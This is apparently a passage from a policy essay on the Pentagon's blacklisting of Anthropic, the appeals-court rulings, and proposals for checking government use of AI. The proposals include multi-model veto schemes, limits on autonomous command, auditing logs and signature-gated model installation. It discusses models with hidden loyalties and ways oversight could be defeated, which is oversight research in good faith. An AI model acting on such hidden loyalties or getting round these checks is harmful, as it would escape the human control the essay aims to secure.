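A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. It rested on a 2018 procurement law covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that manipulation does not require a bad motive, so the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported. The majority accepted that Anthropic could not reach a model already in use, but the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the military will want new versions. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds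 Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The two courts also disagreed about motive. The majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon was trying to expand its business with the company, and that the department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) gives this part of the opinion at length. The timing supports the majority, but it explains the decision to stop buying from Anthropic better than it explains an order to every contractor to shun the company.

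Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts, not restrictions that a company openly writes into a contract. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* added that the majority's reading could cover any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

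On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)), and the court has not yet announced a decision. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Judge Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 20 November Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for war activities (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

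### A private veto

Anthropic was defending the principle that a company may forbid uses of its product that it considers wrong or unsafe. Few people would want a law that forced engineers to build whatever a government asked for.

The Pentagon also had a principle to defend, since voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public, and that a supplier who can withhold technology or attach conditions creates a risk even if it means no harm. As one example, Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to the limits. His other example was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad,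 reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei said afterwards that the company had no objection to that use, but a general might reasonably want to know whether a supplier objects before an operation begins.

If the Pentagon had simply bought AI from another company, it would have respected both principles. Judge Lin wrote that it was free to do so. The Pentagon also had some reason to keep a product it distrusted out of its contractors' weapons. But trying to cut Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military was a punishment, and the government conceded in court that Hegseth had no authority to do this.

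A supplier's refusal to sell AI to the government becomes harder to defend the more effective it is as a safeguard. Eight companies are willing to sell AI to the Pentagon, so one refusal barely restrains it. If the Pentagon depended on a single company, that company's refusal would restrain it a great deal, but it would also give an unelected executive a veto over the government's policy.

Legislation can avoid this problem, because it binds every supplier and voters can get it changed. Forethought points out that Congress has to pass a defence bill every year and that the dispute has drawn legislators' attention to surveillance and autonomous weapons. A statute may also be necessary to protect law-following AI. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, a developer whose model refuses unlawful orders could face the same designation as Anthropic. A law requiring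 such refusals would remove most of that danger.

### Several models and several commanders

A government that buys AI models from several companies can use them as substitutes or as checks on one another. Suppose it has three models, each with an independent 60 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order. If a faction can try another model after a refusal, the order is blocked only when all three refuse, which happens about 22 percent of the time. If all three models must approve the order, any one of them can veto it, and it is blocked about 94 percent of the time.

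Requiring all three companies' models to agree also limits the effect of a secret loyalty in one of them. This takes three times as much computing as using one model, and if each model wrongly refuses one lawful order in a thousand, the three together refuse nearly three in a thousand. Requiring agreement helps less if the companies train their models on similar data or on one another's output, because the models will then tend to make the same mistakes. Whoever maintains the software that collects the three approvals could also defeat the arrangement, so inspectors need to check that software as carefully as the models.

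Limiting the autonomous force that any one person can command would restore the need for many willing officers, which armies have always had. Suppose an unlawful operation required 5,000 machines and each officer had a 90 percent chance of agreeing to take part. If one officer can command 1,000 machines, the operation needs five officers, and the chance that all of them agree is 59 percent. With a limit of 100 machines, it needs fifty officers, and the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. This assumes that the officers decide independently and that no general above them can take over their machines.

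The limit could make it harder to defend a city against thousands of drones, because there may be no time to gather fifty officers. Lawmakers could set a high limit for purely defensive systems and a low one for anything that operates at home. Forethought also suggests confining weapons to set areas and requiring several people to authorise their use. The only specific American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the department can withdraw at any time. The proposed command for autonomous weapons would need new rules anyway, so Congress could attach these limits when it decides whether to authorise the command.

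### Records, auditors and insiders

Forethought wants agencies to log their use of AI and to treat the logs as federal records, which officials may not delete at will. Software would flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. Suppliers can't do this monitoring because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. But Claude Gov already scores requests for risk, and Congress could require the Pentagon to send the highest-risk scores to an outside auditor.

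Auditors will need AI themselves. If an agency's systems take a million actions a day and 100 of them are abuses, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. A sample of 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance, but that is too many for a team of people to review every day. The auditors' model should come from a different company than the agency's, or it may have the same blind spots or hidden loyalty.

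Complete logs can also be dangerous, so it matters who can read them. They would be useful to a foreign spy, or to a president who wanted to know which officials had objected to an order, and they could supply the material for Rozenshtein's presidential oracle. The Government Accountability Office is a good candidate for access because it works for Congress and the president cannot dismiss its head. Forethought proposes increasing the office's capacity to audit AI in national security, though the office would still need agencies to hand over the files.

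Logs don't record why someone gave an order, so investigators will still need testimony from insiders. Under American law, an intelligence employee with an urgent complaint normally goes to an inspector general first, and the agency's head passes the complaint to Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general judged the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. Forethought proposes letting people in national security work speak to Congress directly. More secrets would leak, since legislators don't always keep them. Congress could reduce that risk by naming a few cleared staff from both parties to receive the complaints. Agencies could still punish people who complain by revoking their security clearances, a decision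 that courts rarely review.

### AI for legislatures and courts

Lawmakers and judges will struggle to oversee AI systems they have never used. Forethought suggests training these officials, building AI tools for their work and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until legislators closed it in 1995. With good tools, a small committee staff could compare an agency's budget with its contracts in an afternoon. The tools will sometimes be wrong, and lawyers have already filed court briefs citing cases that an AI invented.

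Congress and the courts need their own AI contracts and more than one supplier, or the executive may be able to take away the tools they use to oversee it. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for the government, announced that Claude would be available to all three branches. After Trump's order in February 2026, the agency removed Anthropic from its AI platform and its main purchasing list. The president's order thus affected a route through which Congress and the courts could buy AI.

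### One project or several

Some people expect the US government to merge the leading AI companies' work into one national project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where AGI means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. They thought merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but they were very unsure. A single project could end the race among American companies, but it might alarm China into racing harder. It could spend more on security, but spies would also try harder to get in.

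Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government-led AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought private companies could not keep their secrets from Chinese intelligence, and he trusted the American constitution's checks more than a chief executive's good intentions. His security argument is strong, since a company has to defend itself against a state. The constitutional argument is weaker because several of those checks depend on people whom AI may replace.

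In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees more state control of AI as close to inevitable. He also thinks it could last, because a government with the best models and control of the chips could use them to watch for competitors and stay ahead. If he is right, a faction that captured a single national project might be almost impossible to remove. He wants the government to divide control of AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outsiders.

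The debate over whether to have one AI project or several is hard to settle partly because the answer depends on the danger. Suppose a faction has a 5 percent chance of capturing any one project, independently of the others. With three projects, it has about a 14 percent chance of capturing at least one and about a 0.01 percent chance of capturing all three. Some dangers, such as the design of a new germ weapon, require only one capable model, so a single well-guarded project is safer against them. Other dangers arise only if a faction has much better AI than everyone else, which would require it to capture or outpace all three projects.

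Keeping several developers would prevent any one group from having the only advanced AI, and requiring outside approval for the most dangerous uses would prevent any developer from using those capabilities alone. The same approvals would have to apply to every company, because otherwise companies that waited for approval would lose to competitors that didn't have to. Foreign rivals would not be bound by these rules, so the government would give up some of its lead. The approving body would also need strong security, since it would learn about every company's best models.

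A crisis might still push a government into creating a single AI project. Forethought recommends having a plan ready, because officials in a hurry tend to use whatever template exists. Its suggestions include a board with members from several groups, compulsory outside audits and an expiry date for the project's powers. It also suggests guaranteeing access to the AI so that no single company controls all of it.

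### Who appoints the overseers

An oversight board offers little protection if one faction appoints all its members. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the members of almost any board within the executive branch. Such a board may catch honest mistakes, but a president who wanted obedient AI could quickly replace its members, and the new members' approvals would make the abuse look lawful.

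Safeguards work better when they spread approvals across different branches of government. Engineers can build computers that run only AI models with valid digital signatures. A law could require signatures from any two of three people, such as a defence official, a judge and someone chosen by the opposition in Congress. A president who controlled the defence official would still have to persuade one of the other two before installing a personally loyal model, and no single signatory could block a needed update.

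A requirement that the opposition approve a military system might not survive in court. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, and approving such a system might count as carrying them out. Congress's own staff can audit these systems, but a veto is probably safest with judges, who already approve searches and surveillance and whom no president can dismiss.

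The law must also specify what happens when an oversight post is empty. When dismissals left the American board that oversees surveillance unable to act, the surveillance continued. If new models needed approval before use, vacancies would delay the president's plans rather than free them from oversight. Models already approved could stay in service, so a dispute over an appointment would not disarm the country.
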